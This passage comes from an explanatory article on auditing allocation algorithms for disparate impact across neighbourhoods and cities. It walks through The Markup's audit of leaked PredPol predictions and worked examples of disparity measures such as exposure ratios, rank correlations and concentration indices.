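# Auditing allocation algorithms for disparate impact across cities and neighbourhoods

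## What does an audit of an allocation algorithm compare?

An allocation algorithm is software that decides or recommends where a limited resource goes, such as police patrols, building inspections, street repairs or housing money. It has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but burdens one demographic group more than others, whatever its designers intended. To check for this, an auditor compares what the software allocated to different places with each place's demographic profile, which is the make-up of its residents by race, ethnicity, income and similar traits. Courts and agencies have their own tests for when a disparity becomes unlawful, but those tests also start from a measured difference.

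The definition of disparate impact doesn't require intent because software can produce the effect without anyone wanting it. The legal scholar Selbst (2018), in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, argued that crime maps built from historical data can lead to more arrests for nuisance crimes in neighbourhoods where mostly people of colour live, and that this will probably happen even when the police act in good faith. It can happen even if race is not an input, since other variables can stand in for it. Selbst also explained that few people know how large the effect is because a police department that cares only about crime control has no incentive to pay to measure it, so the measuring mostly falls to outsiders.

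By the time Selbst wrote, police in Los Angeles, Atlanta, Santa Cruz and Seattle had adopted PredPol, a commercial product that forecasts where property crimes will occur. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) describes several less famous allocation systems in New York. The Fire Department scores buildings from one (highest risk) to nine and uses the scores to schedule inspections among about 330,000 of them. Its model draws on past fires, building characteristics, calls to the city's 311 complaint line, nearby felonies and census data. Ambulance dispatchers use a program that ranks small map regions by travel time, which sets the order in which the system searches for a free crew. Households at risk of homelessness fill in a questionnaire, and those above a points threshold qualify for financial help and case management. Since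 October 2025, outreach workers have also used a score for the risk of landlords harassing tenants to help choose which apartment buildings to visit.

### Burdens and benefits

Suppose a mostly Black neighbourhood and a mostly white one have 10,000 residents each. In a month the first gets 30 units of something and the second gets 20, a ratio of 1.5. If the units are patrols that stop people for minor offences, the mostly Black neighbourhood carries 1.5 times the burden. If they are pothole repairs, the mostly white neighbourhood is at a disadvantage. The ratio is the same in both cases, so the auditor has to decide beforehand whether getting more is better or worse.

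Some resources are hard to classify as a benefit or a burden because they can be both. A fire inspection may save lives in a building and may also cost its owner a fine. Police patrols protect people but also stop them, and Selbst complained that under predictive policing, heavily policed communities got the arrests while their own needs went unmet. New York's police use ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, to respond faster to shootings, and according to the city's description, locations with many alerts may need more police resources. A resident could reasonably want the faster response and resent the extra policing. In such cases it is better to audit the parts separately, for example response times to emergency calls as a benefit and stops for minor offences as a burden, because a single ratio for policing would let one cancel the other.

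### Three ingredients

Every audit of this kind needs a record of where resources went, data on who lives in each place, and a geographic link between the two. Given a list of inspected addresses, for example, the auditor finds each address's census area, counts the inspections in each area, divides by the number of residents, and compares the resulting rate with the area's racial or income make-up.

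An audit that starts from a list of allocations leaves out the places that got nothing, which can reverse the disparity it finds. Suppose four areas have 1,000 residents each, two mostly Black and two mostly white. The Black areas got 0 and 6 repairs and the white areas got 4 each, so the rates are 3 repairs per 1,000 residents in the Black areas and 4 in the white ones. An auditor who starts from the repair list misses the area with no repairs, and so finds 6 per 1,000 for Black areas against 4 for white areas. Starting from the full list of census areas and attaching repairs to it avoids the error.

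Auditors also need to know whether a record shows what the algorithm recommended or what the city delivered. The New York report grades each tool by autonomy and classes the fire, ambulance and tenant-harassment tools as "informative", meaning that staff may use or disregard the output. A file of risk scores can therefore differ from a file of completed inspections. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) urge auditors to study systems as people actually use them, since staff can bring back a bias that the software lacks. This is a reason to get both files where possible when auditing allocations. An auditor with only one file can describe either the recommendation or the delivery, and should say which.

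The population figures come from the US Census Bureau, which divides the country into nested areas. According to the Census Bureau's *Geography Program Glossary*, the smallest is the block, often an ordinary city block with a street on each side. Blocks make up block groups, which generally hold 600 to 3,000 people, and block groups make up census tracts, which hold 1,200 to 8,000 and ideally about 4,000. The Bureau calls a city, town or similar settlement a "place". Tracts and block groups never cross a county line, but a block group can cross a city limit, so some people in a city's outermost block groups may live outside the city. UC Irvine Libraries note that the Bureau publishes only full-count data for blocks, because a sample would be too small to protect respondents' anonymity. Local income figures, and most local figures on race in audits, come instead from the American Community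 Survey (ACS), the Bureau's continuous sample survey, which publishes estimates for areas no smaller than block groups. According to Census Reporter, a website that explains census data, one-year estimates exist only for areas of 65,000 people or more, while block groups get five-year averages. An auditor may therefore be comparing one month of patrols with population estimates averaged over five years, each with a margin of error.

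Sometimes the allocation algorithm uses the same survey as the audit. New York's Civic Engagement Commission assigns interpreters to polling sites partly by using ACS estimates for 2019 to 2023 to work out how many voting-age citizens with limited English could turn up at each site. An audit that compared those assignments with the same estimates would find a good match even if the survey had missed half the speakers of a language. A useful check would need some other count, such as the number of voters who asked for an interpreter.

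### Within a city, or between cities

The claim that the software sends more patrols to Black areas can mean that neighbourhoods with more Black residents get more patrols than other neighbourhoods in the same city, or that cities with more Black residents get more patrols than other cities. Either can be true without the other, as two invented cities show. Each has 100,000 residents, and for simplicity Black residents and everyone else live in separate neighbourhoods.

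| Case | City | Black share of residents | Patrols per 1,000 residents, Black neighbourhoods | Patrols per 1,000 residents, other neighbourhoods | Patrols per 1,000 residents, whole city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Eastport | 20% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A | Weston | 60% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | Eastport | 20% | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| B | Weston | 60% | 24 | 14 | 20 |

In case A, every neighbourhood within a city gets the same number of patrols, but Weston, whose Black share of the population is three times Eastport's, gets three times as many patrols as Eastport. In case B, the two cities get the same total, so a comparison of cities shows no disparity, but Black neighbourhoods in Eastport get 2.7 times the patrols of the rest of the city.

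Pooling residents from different cities can mislead an auditor. In case A, the average Black resident of the two cities lives where there are 25 patrols per 1,000 people, and the average other resident lives where there are about 17. The ratio is 1.5, and an auditor could easily report that the software targets Black neighbourhoods, although it treated all neighbourhoods within each city alike.

Whether an audit compares neighbourhoods or cities also determines who is responsible for any gap it finds. Within a city, one police department divides its officers among neighbourhoods, so it is responsible for a gap between them. No single body divides officers between Eastport and Weston, and a gap between them may arise because Weston has a larger police budget, records crime more diligently, or bought a fuller version of the product. Some allocators do work across cities, such as an internet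 company that chooses where to lay fibre or a state agency that divides a grant, and for them the natural comparison is between cities. That comparison is harder to make with confidence because a large city contains hundreds or thousands of block groups, while an audit may cover only a few dozen cities.

### How outsiders get the records

Census figures are free to anyone. The record of allocations is the scarce ingredient, and auditors have four main ways of getting it.

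The most conventional way to get the data is a public records request under a freedom of information law, but these requests are slow. *NYC Government Flouting Freedom of Information Law* (2025), by Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government, estimates that New York City receives roughly 170,000 requests a year and that 16% are still open after a year. Some agencies do not use the city's request portal, and some do not publish what they release, so the next person may have to request the same records again. An auditor can measure a disparity using only the algorithm's outputs and their locations. Inspecting the software itself may be harder because vendors often keep their training data secret, as ShotSpotter's does.

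Leaks are rarer than data requests but sometimes far richer. Reporters found millions of PredPol's crime predictions for dozens of cities on an unsecured server, and that file made possible the best-known audit in this field. A leak can provide data on many cities in one format, which separate requests are unlikely to do, but nobody vouches that the data is complete.

Some services, such as internet providers, have a public lookup page where a visitor enters an address and sees what is offered there. A program can submit thousands of addresses and save the replies. Vecchione and colleagues describe a related technique, the "sock puppet", in which programs impersonate a platform's users. They compare it with the correspondence studies of social science, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ in the applicant's apparent race. Those researchers can change the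 name on a résumé and keep everything else the same, but the auditor of a lookup page can only compare places that also differ in other ways. The audit's evidence is therefore weaker than an experiment's, however many addresses the program submits.

The fourth way is a law that requires governments to disclose their algorithms. New York City's Local Law 35 is the leading American example, and Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) counts New York among only a few cities that publish which algorithms their agencies use. Each year agencies must report any tool that uses machine learning, predictive analytics or similar data analysis to make or assist policy decisions that materially affect the public. Agencies reported 31 tools to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation for 2022, 46 for 2023, 55 for 2024 and 86 for 2025. In the latest round, 19 of the 58 participating agencies reported at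 least one tool.

The list can help an auditor find tools, but it has gaps. Agencies fill in 18 items per tool, including its purpose, its vendor and its types of input and output data, but none covers how much each neighbourhood received. The categories can also mislead. "Resource allocation" is one of six purposes on the form, but the fire-inspection scores are listed under "risk management" and ShotSpotter under "data management", so a search for "resource allocation" misses both. The housing department reported no tools, although it built the tenant-harassment model, which is listed under the Department of Social Services because that department's outreach unit uses it.

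The definition leaves a larger gap. In one of the office's examples, an agency's leaders consult a dashboard of performance figures and then move staff between parts of the city. This does not count as using an algorithmic tool, because displaying figures is not the required kind of data analysis. An agency that uses a statistical model to pick ten neighbourhoods a quarter for mobile services does have to report. Yet both agencies decide which neighbourhoods get service, and the method makes no difference to residents who are left out.

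In November 2025 the New York City Council unanimously passed the GUARD Act, a package of bills that City & State (2025) counts as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's algorithms. According to the New York City Council (2025), the bills provide for an Office of Algorithmic Accountability that analyses agencies' tools and takes corrective action, and for a public list of the AI systems it has assessed before deployment. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports the state comptroller's finding that the city had only partially implemented recommendations it received in 2023 on how government should use AI. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) found that enacted AI laws elsewhere in the country remain few and narrow, despite all the bills introduced.

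### Why the cities with records are not a random sample

An audit can include a city only if the city bought the software, kept the output, and then released the output or lost control of it. Each step excludes some cities. Federal funding influenced which cities got the software early on. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* recounts how the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, funded seven agencies to develop predictive models in 2009 and backed trials in Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2011. Whether a city releases its output depends on state law, how persistent the requester is, and how much the agency fears what the output will show.

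The last of these can badly distort an average. Suppose 100 cities use the same product. In 50 of them Black and white neighbourhoods get equal patrols, a ratio of 1.0, and in the other 50 the ratio is 1.6, so the true average is 1.3. If 60% of the cities with equal patrols answer a records request and only 20% of the others do, the auditor receives 30 files with a ratio of 1.0 and 10 with a ratio of 1.6. The reported average is then 1.15, half the true excess over 1.0. Writing to 1,000 cities would not help, because the same response rates would give the same 1.15, with a narrower and more misleading margin of error. The bias can also run the other way, if journalists send their requests mainly to cities where residents have already complained. Leaked data do not depend on agencies' willingness to respond, but they still cover only the vendor's customers, and perhaps only some of those.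 The auditor can compare the cities in the sample with the product's other users on size, region, income and racial make-up, and state which cities the average describes.

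## What does a real audit across many cities look like?

The best-known audit of an allocation algorithm across many cities began with the PredPol leak. Reporters from The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, and the technology site Gizmodo analysed the leaked predictions and published their findings in December 2021. The Markup also published its method and a data sheet for each city, so readers can retrace the analysis almost step by step. The findings are now historical, because the predictions date from 2018 to early 2021 and the company has since closed.

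Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed PredPol from a model of earthquake aftershocks and released it in 2011. According to Sankin, Mehrotra and colleagues, in *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*, a police department sent the software a feed of crime reports and chose which crimes to forecast. The software used only the time, place and type of past crimes. For each police shift, it returned a map of boxes measuring 500 feet by 500 feet, and the company advised officers to spend their free time in those boxes.

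Before 2021, outside researchers could only run simulations. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran drug-crime records from Oakland, California, through PredPol's published algorithm and found that it would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. In 2018 a team led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have led to two to four times as many patrols for Latino residents as for White residents, and 1.5 to 2.5 times as many for Black residents. Neither study used predictions that a police department had received.

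### From 7.8 million predictions to 5.9 million

Dhruv Mehrotra, then a data journalist at Gizmodo, had built a search engine for police records. According to The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021), his first search was for "PredPol", and it turned up some Los Angeles police files. He altered the web address and reached the rest of the files on the unsecured server. The team downloaded everything in June 2020 and again on 31 January 2021, and counted 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions. (Sankin and colleagues put the January download at 7.4 million.)

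Six of the 70 folders were empty, and ten more held less than six months of predictions. Some of the others belonged to private security firms or foreign clients, including one forecasting oil theft in Venezuela and another forecasting protests in Bahrain. The auditors excluded all of these and kept only the 38 American city and county police agencies whose use of the product they could confirm from the agency, a contract or press reports. For 20 of these agencies, they also deleted predictions that fell outside the dates when the department was a customer, leaving 5.9 million predictions across the 38 agencies.

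Next they listed every block group in each jurisdiction, because starting from the allocations would have left out the 10% or so with no predictions. For a city police force they took all the block groups in the city. For a sheriff they used the office's own patrol map, since a sheriff may not patrol every town in the county. They used the Census Bureau's geocoder to find the census area containing each prediction's coordinates, and dropped the 780 of 110,814 locations that it could not place. Finally they added race and income figures from the five-year ACS for 2018, which the Bureau collected from 2014 to 2018, so these figures are mostly older than the predictions.

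The 38 jurisdictions differ widely in size and in how many predictions they received. Jacksonville, Texas, has 13 block groups and Los Angeles has 2,515. Cocoa, Florida, contributed 197 days of predictions and Decatur, Georgia, contributed 1,074. The average block group received 8 predictions in one jurisdiction and 7,967 in another. The auditors therefore calculated every measure separately for each jurisdiction before looking for a pattern across all 38. This avoided the pooling error in the example of Eastport and Weston.

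### The most-targeted areas against the whole city

For their main measure the auditors sorted each jurisdiction's block groups by the number of predictions and marked off the top 5%, the 5% around the median and the bottom 5%. They worked out each racial group's share of the residents in each set and compared it with the group's share of the whole jurisdiction. They did the same for households in several income bands. The Markup's *Decatur, Ga* and The Markup's *Tacoma, Wash*, two of the city data sheets, give these percentages:

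| City | Block groups | Black residents | Latino residents | White residents | Households under $45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decatur | Most targeted | 40.8 | 0.2 | 37.9 | 33.3 |
| Decatur | Around the median | 0.0 | 0.1 | 67.7 | 5.0 |
| Decatur | Least targeted | 0.6 | 0.4 | 77.8 | 5.7 |
| Decatur | Whole city | 13.7 | 0.6 | 64.0 | 17.1 |
| Tacoma | Most targeted | 6.6 | 10.2 | 49.7 | 42.0 |
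| Tacoma | Around the median | 1.8 | 1.9 | 58.8 | 17.0 |
| Tacoma | Least targeted | 0.5 | 3.8 | 70.1 | 17.6 |
| Tacoma | Whole city | 3.7 | 4.3 | 54.4 | 25.2 |

In Decatur, the Black share of the most-targeted area is three times the Black share of the city, while Latino residents are under-represented there. In Tacoma, both groups are over-represented. The racial shares add up to well under 100%, which is consistent with the auditors using the low end of each census estimate. One city's result can also depend on a small population. Decatur's most-targeted 5% is one of its 20 block groups, none of which has more than about 2,800 residents.

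In at least 25 of the 38 jurisdictions, Black residents made up a larger share of the population in the most-targeted block groups than in the jurisdiction as a whole. The same was true of Latino residents in at least 21, Asian residents in at least 13 and White residents in at least 8. In the least-targeted block groups, White residents were over-represented in at least 28 jurisdictions, Latino residents in at least 7 and Black residents in at least 6. These counts are minimums because the auditors ran the analysis with each census estimate and with both ends of its margin of error, then reported the lowest count. Counts of opposite outcomes therefore need not add up to 38.

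The Markup's conclusion gives a higher count of at least 32 jurisdictions where Black or Latino residents were over-represented. If this includes every place where at least one of the two groups was over-represented, it must be at least as high as either group's own count. Decatur, for example, qualifies on its Black residents alone. If each group had an even chance of being over-represented, independently of the other, we would expect 28 or 29 of the 38 places to qualify by chance. The separate counts of 25 and 21 are a better guide to what happened to each group.

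Counting jurisdictions also doesn't show how large each disparity is. A city with a gap of half a percentage point would add as much to the count as Portage, Michigan, where the Black share of the most-targeted block groups was at least seven times that of the city. The auditors therefore also averaged the differences. In the most-targeted block groups, the Black share was on average 28% higher than in the jurisdiction as a whole, the Latino share 16% higher and the White share 17% lower. At that rate, the most-targeted areas of a city that is 20% Black would be about 26% Black, which is a real difference but much smaller than those in the most striking cities.

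The pattern for income was similar. The auditors counted households with incomes below $45,000, close to the limit for a family of four to qualify for free or cheaper school meals. These households were over-represented in the most-targeted block groups in at least 27 jurisdictions, and households with incomes above $200,000 were over-represented in at least 8. On average, the share of low-income households was 18% higher in the most-targeted block groups than in the whole jurisdiction, and the share of households above $200,000 was 26% lower.

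In ten jurisdictions, more than 5% of block groups had no predictions and so tied for last place, which meant the auditors needed a rule for choosing the bottom 5%. They picked the most populous of the tied block groups. When they reran the analysis with all the tied block groups included, the number of jurisdictions with a racial disparity changed by at most two.

### Measures that use every block group

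The top, middle and bottom sets leave out about 85% of a city's block groups, so the auditors added three measures that cover all of them.

One method split each jurisdiction at the median number of predictions and measured what share of each group lived on the side with more predictions. If predictions were unrelated to where each group lived, roughly half of every group would live on each side. In at least 29 jurisdictions, most of the Black or Latino population lived on the side with more predictions. Most White residents lived on the side with fewer predictions in 20 jurisdictions, but most Black residents did so in only 4 and most Latino residents in 7. Most low-income households lived on the side with more predictions in 33 jurisdictions, while most households earning above $200,000 did so in 13.

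The auditors also calculated a Spearman rank correlation for each group in each jurisdiction. This measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orderings through 0 for no relationship to −1 for exactly opposite ones. For example, if five block groups received 900, 400, 150, 20 and 0 predictions, and their populations are 30%, 45%, 10%, 12% and 5% Black, the orderings by predictions and by Black share nearly match, and the correlation is 0.8. If the first block group had received 12,000 predictions instead, the correlation would still be 0.8, because only the order counts. This is useful here because a few block groups in the leak had more than 11,000 predictions and would otherwise have dominated the result.

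The median correlations across the 38 jurisdictions were weak:

| Residents or households | Median correlation with predictions |
|---|---|
| Black | 0.16 |
| Latino | 0.14 |
| Asian | −0.07 |
| White | −0.26 |
| Household income under $45,000 | 0.27 |
| $75,000 to $100,000 | −0.10 |
| $125,000 to $150,000 | −0.21 |
| Over $200,000 | −0.21 |

The Markup's editor wrote that nearly everywhere PredPol was in use, whiter neighbourhoods got fewer predictions. That is too strong for a median correlation of −0.26, which leaves plenty of White neighbourhoods with many predictions and Black ones with few. The auditors acknowledged that the medians were low and said the correlations varied a lot between jurisdictions, perhaps because some are much more segregated than others. They also thought the figures conservative, because a limited check found wider disparities between single census blocks than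 between block groups. The Markup lists the variable as each group's population but describes the results in terms of each group's share of residents, so it is unclear which was used. The two can give different results, because a block group with more people may have more residents of every group and more predictions too.

The last of the three sorted each jurisdiction's block groups into ten equal bins, from fewest predictions to most, calculated the demographic makeup of each bin, and averaged the bins across jurisdictions. The Black and Latino shares rose with the number of predictions and the White share fell, so the disparity was not confined to a handful of extreme places. The average gives every jurisdiction the same weight, even though a bin in Los Angeles holds about 250 block groups and a bin in Jacksonville holds one or two.

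The auditors also made a comparison that did not depend on race or income estimates. They took the locations of 4,001 public and subsidised housing sites, shelters and similar housing from federal records and counted the predictions around them. In 22 jurisdictions, more than three quarters of the sites were in block groups with more predictions than the median. In ten jurisdictions, the software predicted a crime on blocks with public housing nearly every day the department used it. At the Sweet Union Apartments in Jacksonville, it made 3,276 predictions of assault in 614 days. Police records list 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence.

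### What the auditors could not find out

The leaked files contained only recommendations, so the auditors asked departments for the logs that PredPol kept of officers' visits to its boxes. Nearly every department refused, many saying they had dropped the software and could no longer open the logs. Portage supplied two days of data. Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more, but its logs showed almost no visits. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general had found that officers spent less than a minute at most locations and more than an hour at some. The audit can therefore show which residents would have had more police contact if departments had followed the software, but not which residents actually did.

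The auditors also did not assess the predictions' accuracy in 2021. The product was meant to prevent crimes by putting an officer nearby, so when no crime followed a prediction, either the prediction was wrong or the patrol had worked, and nobody could tell which without the logs.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) later used Plainfield's logs to test how often the predictions matched reported crimes. Officers had visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and the department said even those visits were coincidences. The reporters compared the 23,631 predictions that officers had not visited, all from 2018, with crime reports. Fewer than 100 of them, under half a percent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type during the predicted shift. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

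A low rate was almost inevitable, because Plainfield received about 80 predictions a day and never had more than 22 reported crimes of any type in a day. If all 22 had fallen in different boxes, 72% of that day's predictions would still have failed. The test also didn't compare PredPol's boxes with boxes chosen by police analysts or at random, so it can't show whether PredPol did better. It does show that if police had followed the predictions, residents of the boxes would have had many patrols for each crime police could hope to prevent. Plainfield is also only one town, and it says it never used the software to direct patrols.

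The auditors had more success with arrest records. They sent more than 100 public records requests to 43 agencies, and 11 of them supplied records of about 270,000 arrests. In the predicted areas, the arrest rate was the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. The auditors found no strong correlation between predictions and arrests in any department, and no department could name an arrest that a prediction had led to.

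Over the whole period, however, the block groups with the most predictions had more arrests per resident than the rest of the jurisdiction in all 11 places. In Salisbury, Maryland, their arrest rate was nearly seven times that of the city. The two findings are compatible because the software learned from past crime reports, so it would point to places where police were already making arrests, even if no officer ever acted on its output. The Markup concluded that at best the algorithm reproduced existing policing and at worst would reinforce it. The arrest data support the conclusion that it reproduced existing policing, but the auditors had no data to test whether it also reinforced it.

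### Ten places outside the trend

The auditors did not find the same pattern of race and income in ten jurisdictions: Livermore, California; Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana; Forsyth County, Georgia; Boone County, Indiana; Temple Terrace and Ocoee, Florida; West Springfield, Massachusetts; South Jordan, Utah; Piscataway, New Jersey; and Farmers Branch, Texas. They looked at where the predictions fell there and found that many in Farmers Branch were for shopping-centre car parks and other businesses in affluent White areas, while many in Piscataway were for main roads. The audit method had counted all of these predictions as affecting the people who lived nearby.

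This explanation is plausible, but The Markup describes looking closely only at the jurisdictions that broke the trend. Poor neighbourhoods also have shopping centres and main roads, and predictions there would have inflated the disparity in some of the other 28 jurisdictions. A fair check would have removed commercial locations in every jurisdiction.

### The company's reply

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, accepted that the files appeared to come from his company's software but called the data incomplete and erroneous. He named two errors but did not explain what was missing.

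One objection was that Jacksonville had accidentally set up duplicate shifts and so received extra predictions. The auditors kept these predictions because the police department had received them. The objection weakens the audit's most dramatic example, a Jacksonville block group of 1,810 people with 12,187 predictions in under two years. It matters much less for the counts of jurisdictions, because Jacksonville is one of 38 and duplication across the whole town would barely change the ranking of its block groups.

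The other was that for at least 20 departments the server held "zombie reports", which the company had generated for internal testing after a department stopped using the software. The auditors had already found stray dates in exactly 20 departments and deleted those predictions. They offered to check their dates with MacDonald. He instead offered them free use of the software on public crime data if they dropped the leaked files. They declined, and he stopped replying.

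His more serious argument was that the software had no information about race or income, and that if some areas received more boxes, it was because people there reported more crime. He said an alternative version the founders had tested in 2018, which spread predictions more evenly, would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

Sankin and colleagues answered with federal surveys, which show that victims reported only 40% of violent crimes and under a third of property crimes in 2020, and that White victims of violence were less likely to report than Black or Hispanic ones. In one five-year study, people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than people earning $25,000 or less. Differences of this size would skew the predictions but are too small to explain the widest gaps. In Elgin, Illinois, the software made 2,900 predictions for one low-income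 housing complex and 154 for a mostly White area four miles away. Either the complex had far more crime or police recorded far more of it there, and the auditors lacked the data to tell which. MacDonald's argument could therefore be right about some cities, and a comparison with population alone cannot rule it out.

His claim that the input consisted of crimes reported by victims was weaker. Police officers and experts told the reporters that the feeds also included incidents officers had recorded themselves. Four agencies (Boone County, Piscataway, Niles in Illinois and Clovis in California) had the software predict drug crimes, which police find mostly where they look for them. MacDonald said the company advised against this but left the decision to its clients.

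Of the 38 agencies, 13 responded to the findings, and 11 of those had stopped using the software. Only Elgin's police, whose deputy chief compared the software to "policing bias-by-proxy", expressed concern about the disparities.

### What became of PredPol

The company had renamed itself Geolitica in March 2021. Two years later SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software, ResourceRouter. Geolitica was due to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking told The Markup that it would build some of Geolitica's algorithms into its systems but had not bought any crime-prediction technology or source code. It had bought HunchLab, a competitor of PredPol, in 2018.

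SoundThinking's ResourceRouter does a similar job. The company's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2023, describes software that directs officers to the part of their beat with the highest forecast risk of crime during the shift, often for 15 minutes at a time. SoundThinking says it selects crime data less prone to enforcement bias and guards against both over-policing and under-policing. Atlas of Surveillance's *Worcester Police Department*, an entry in a public database of police technology, lists the Massachusetts department's use of ResourceRouter as predictive policing. SoundThinking (2026) still listed the software as a product in March 2026, and a company press release said adoption had more than doubled. The 2021 figures cannot be applied to ResourceRouter, which uses different inputs and a different model, so an auditor would need a file of ResourceRouter's own recommendations.

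## Which numbers express a disparity?

In the PredPol audit, the Black share of the population in the most-targeted part of Decatur was three times that of the city, yet the median rank correlation between predictions and Black residents across all jurisdictions was only 0.16. Both figures can be right, because the first compares the most-targeted part of one city with the whole city, while the second summarises how consistently predictions rose with Black residents across all jurisdictions.

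Linden, an invented town, has four neighbourhoods of 1,000 people each. An algorithm schedules repair visits, and in one year it sends 140.

| Neighbourhood | Group A residents | Group B residents | Repair visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 60 |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 40 |
| 3 | 200 | 800 | 30 |
| 4 | 100 | 900 | 10 |
| Whole town | 1,600 | 2,400 | 140 |

### Exposure rates

A group's exposure rate is the average allocation per resident in the places where its members live, weighted by how many of them live in each. If Aᵢ is the number of group A members in area i, and rᵢ is the allocation per resident there, then:

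exposure rate of group A = Σ(Aᵢ × rᵢ) ÷ ΣAᵢ

The sign Σ means "add up over all areas". For group A in Linden, the sum is (800 × 60 + 500 × 40 + 200 × 30 + 100 × 10) ÷ 1,600, or 46.9 visits per 1,000 people. For group B it is (200 × 60 + 500 × 40 + 800 × 30 + 900 × 10) ÷ 2,400, or 27.1. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an exposure ratio of 1.73, and subtracting gives an exposure difference of 19.8 visits per 1,000. Repairs are a benefit, so the lower rate puts group B at a disadvantage.

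The exposure rate describes the places where people live, not what each person received. Even if all 40 visits in neighbourhood 2 had gone to group B's homes, group A's rate would still be 46.9.

Air pollution researchers use the same formula. Koolik, Alvarado and colleagues (2024), in *PM2.5 exposure disparities persist despite strict vehicle emissions controls in California*, combined modelled concentrations of fine particles from road vehicles with census counts. They found that in 2019 the exposure rate of Hispanic Californians was 13.9% above the state average and that of white Californians 15.5% below it. Even a correct average hides variation within a group. The most exposed tenth of Hispanic Californians, for example, had more than twice the state average exposure.

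### Shares, ranks and the concentration index

The over-representation ratio is a group's share of residents in the most-targeted areas divided by its share of the whole city. Group A makes up 80% of neighbourhood 1 and 40% of Linden, so its ratio in the top neighbourhood is 2.0. The ratio depends heavily on how many neighbourhoods the auditor counts as most targeted. It is 1.63 for the top two, 1.25 for the top three, and necessarily 1.0 for all four. In California in 2019, Hispanic residents made up 50.8% of the tenth of the population living with the most pollution and 37.6% of the state, a ratio of 1.35. The same data give a ratio of 1.14 when the group's exposure rate is compared with the state average.

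The over-representation ratio also has a ceiling, because no group can make up more than 100% of an area. The ratio can be at most 2.5 for a group that makes up 40% of a city, and 1.25 for one that makes up 80%. An audit that ranks cities by this measure will therefore tend to find the largest disparities where the group is small.

The rank correlation that the PredPol auditors used has a simple formula when there are no ties:

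rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of areas and d is the difference between an area's rank by group A's share of residents and its rank by visits. In Linden the two ranks match in every area, so every d is zero and the correlation is 1.0.

Health researchers often use another measure, the concentration index. Schlotheuber and Hosseinpoor (2022), in *Summary Measures of Health Inequality*, explain that it requires groups with a natural order, such as income bands, and ranks the population from the most disadvantaged (0) to the most advantaged (1). Racial groups have no such order, but an auditor can order the neighbourhoods instead, here from the highest share of group A to the lowest. Each neighbourhood takes the midpoint of its stretch of the ranking, so Linden's four midpoints X are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If pᵢ is an area's share of the population, then:

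absolute concentration index = Σ pᵢ(2Xᵢ − 1)rᵢ

For Linden this comes to −10 visits per 1,000. Dividing by the town's average of 35 gives the relative index, −0.29, on a scale from −1 to 1. The minus sign means visits are concentrated at the end of the ranking where group A's share is highest.

The better-known Gini coefficient works in a similar way but ranks places by the allocation itself, so it ignores who lives there. Linden's Gini coefficient is 0.29. If groups A and B swapped homes, it would still be 0.29, while the concentration index would change from −0.29 to +0.29. Both kinds of information mattered in *Nonuniform and inequitable healthcare accessibility losses during flooding-amplified congestion across US cities* (Dave, Tantary and colleagues, 2026), which simulated how floods cut off access to hospitals in 30 cities. Houston had the largest rise in the Gini coefficient, but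 Dallas had the largest shift in losses towards socially vulnerable residents.

### How two cities can swap places

Suppose three more towns have exactly the same residents as Linden but send out different numbers of visits.

| Town | Visits to neighbourhoods 1 to 4 | Exposure rates, A and B | Exposure ratio | Exposure difference | Over-representation ratio, top neighbourhood | Rank correlation | Relative concentration index |
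|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linden | 60, 40, 30, 10 | 46.9 and 27.1 | 1.73 | 19.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.29 |
| Marston | 160, 130, 110, 80 | 139.4 and 107.1 | 1.30 | 32.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.14 |
| Colby | 38, 36, 34, 32 | 36.5 and 34.0 | 1.07 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.04 |
| Denton | 55, 60, 5, 10 | 47.5 and 22.5 | 2.11 | 25.0 | 1.25 | 0.6 | −0.37 |

Linden is more unequal than Marston by the ratio but less unequal by the difference. Marston sends more visits everywhere, so its larger gap is a smaller proportion of what each group gets. Adding ten visits to every neighbourhood in a town shrinks the ratio without changing the difference, while doubling every neighbourhood's visits doubles the difference without changing the ratio. The two measures can rank cities in opposite orders whenever the cities' overall levels of visits differ.

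The over-representation ratio puts Denton last, behind Colby, although Colby treats its neighbourhoods almost alike. The ratio depends only on which neighbourhood came top, and in Denton neighbourhood 2 had five more visits than neighbourhood 1. The rank correlation also wrongly puts Denton behind Colby, for a similar reason. Colby gets a perfect 1.0 because its tiny differences all run in the same direction.

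Measures that use only the order of the neighbourhoods also do not reflect how segregated a town is. Suppose Linden's group A residents were spread almost evenly, with 430, 410, 390 and 370 in the four neighbourhoods. The order would be unchanged, so the rank correlation would still be 1.0 and the concentration index −0.29, but the exposure ratio would fall from 1.73 to 1.05 because the two groups would live in much the same places.

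The ranking of real systems can also depend on the measure used. In *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026), the difference between error rates, their ratio and a measure based on sample sizes rank the same classification algorithms differently.

### Ratios with a small base

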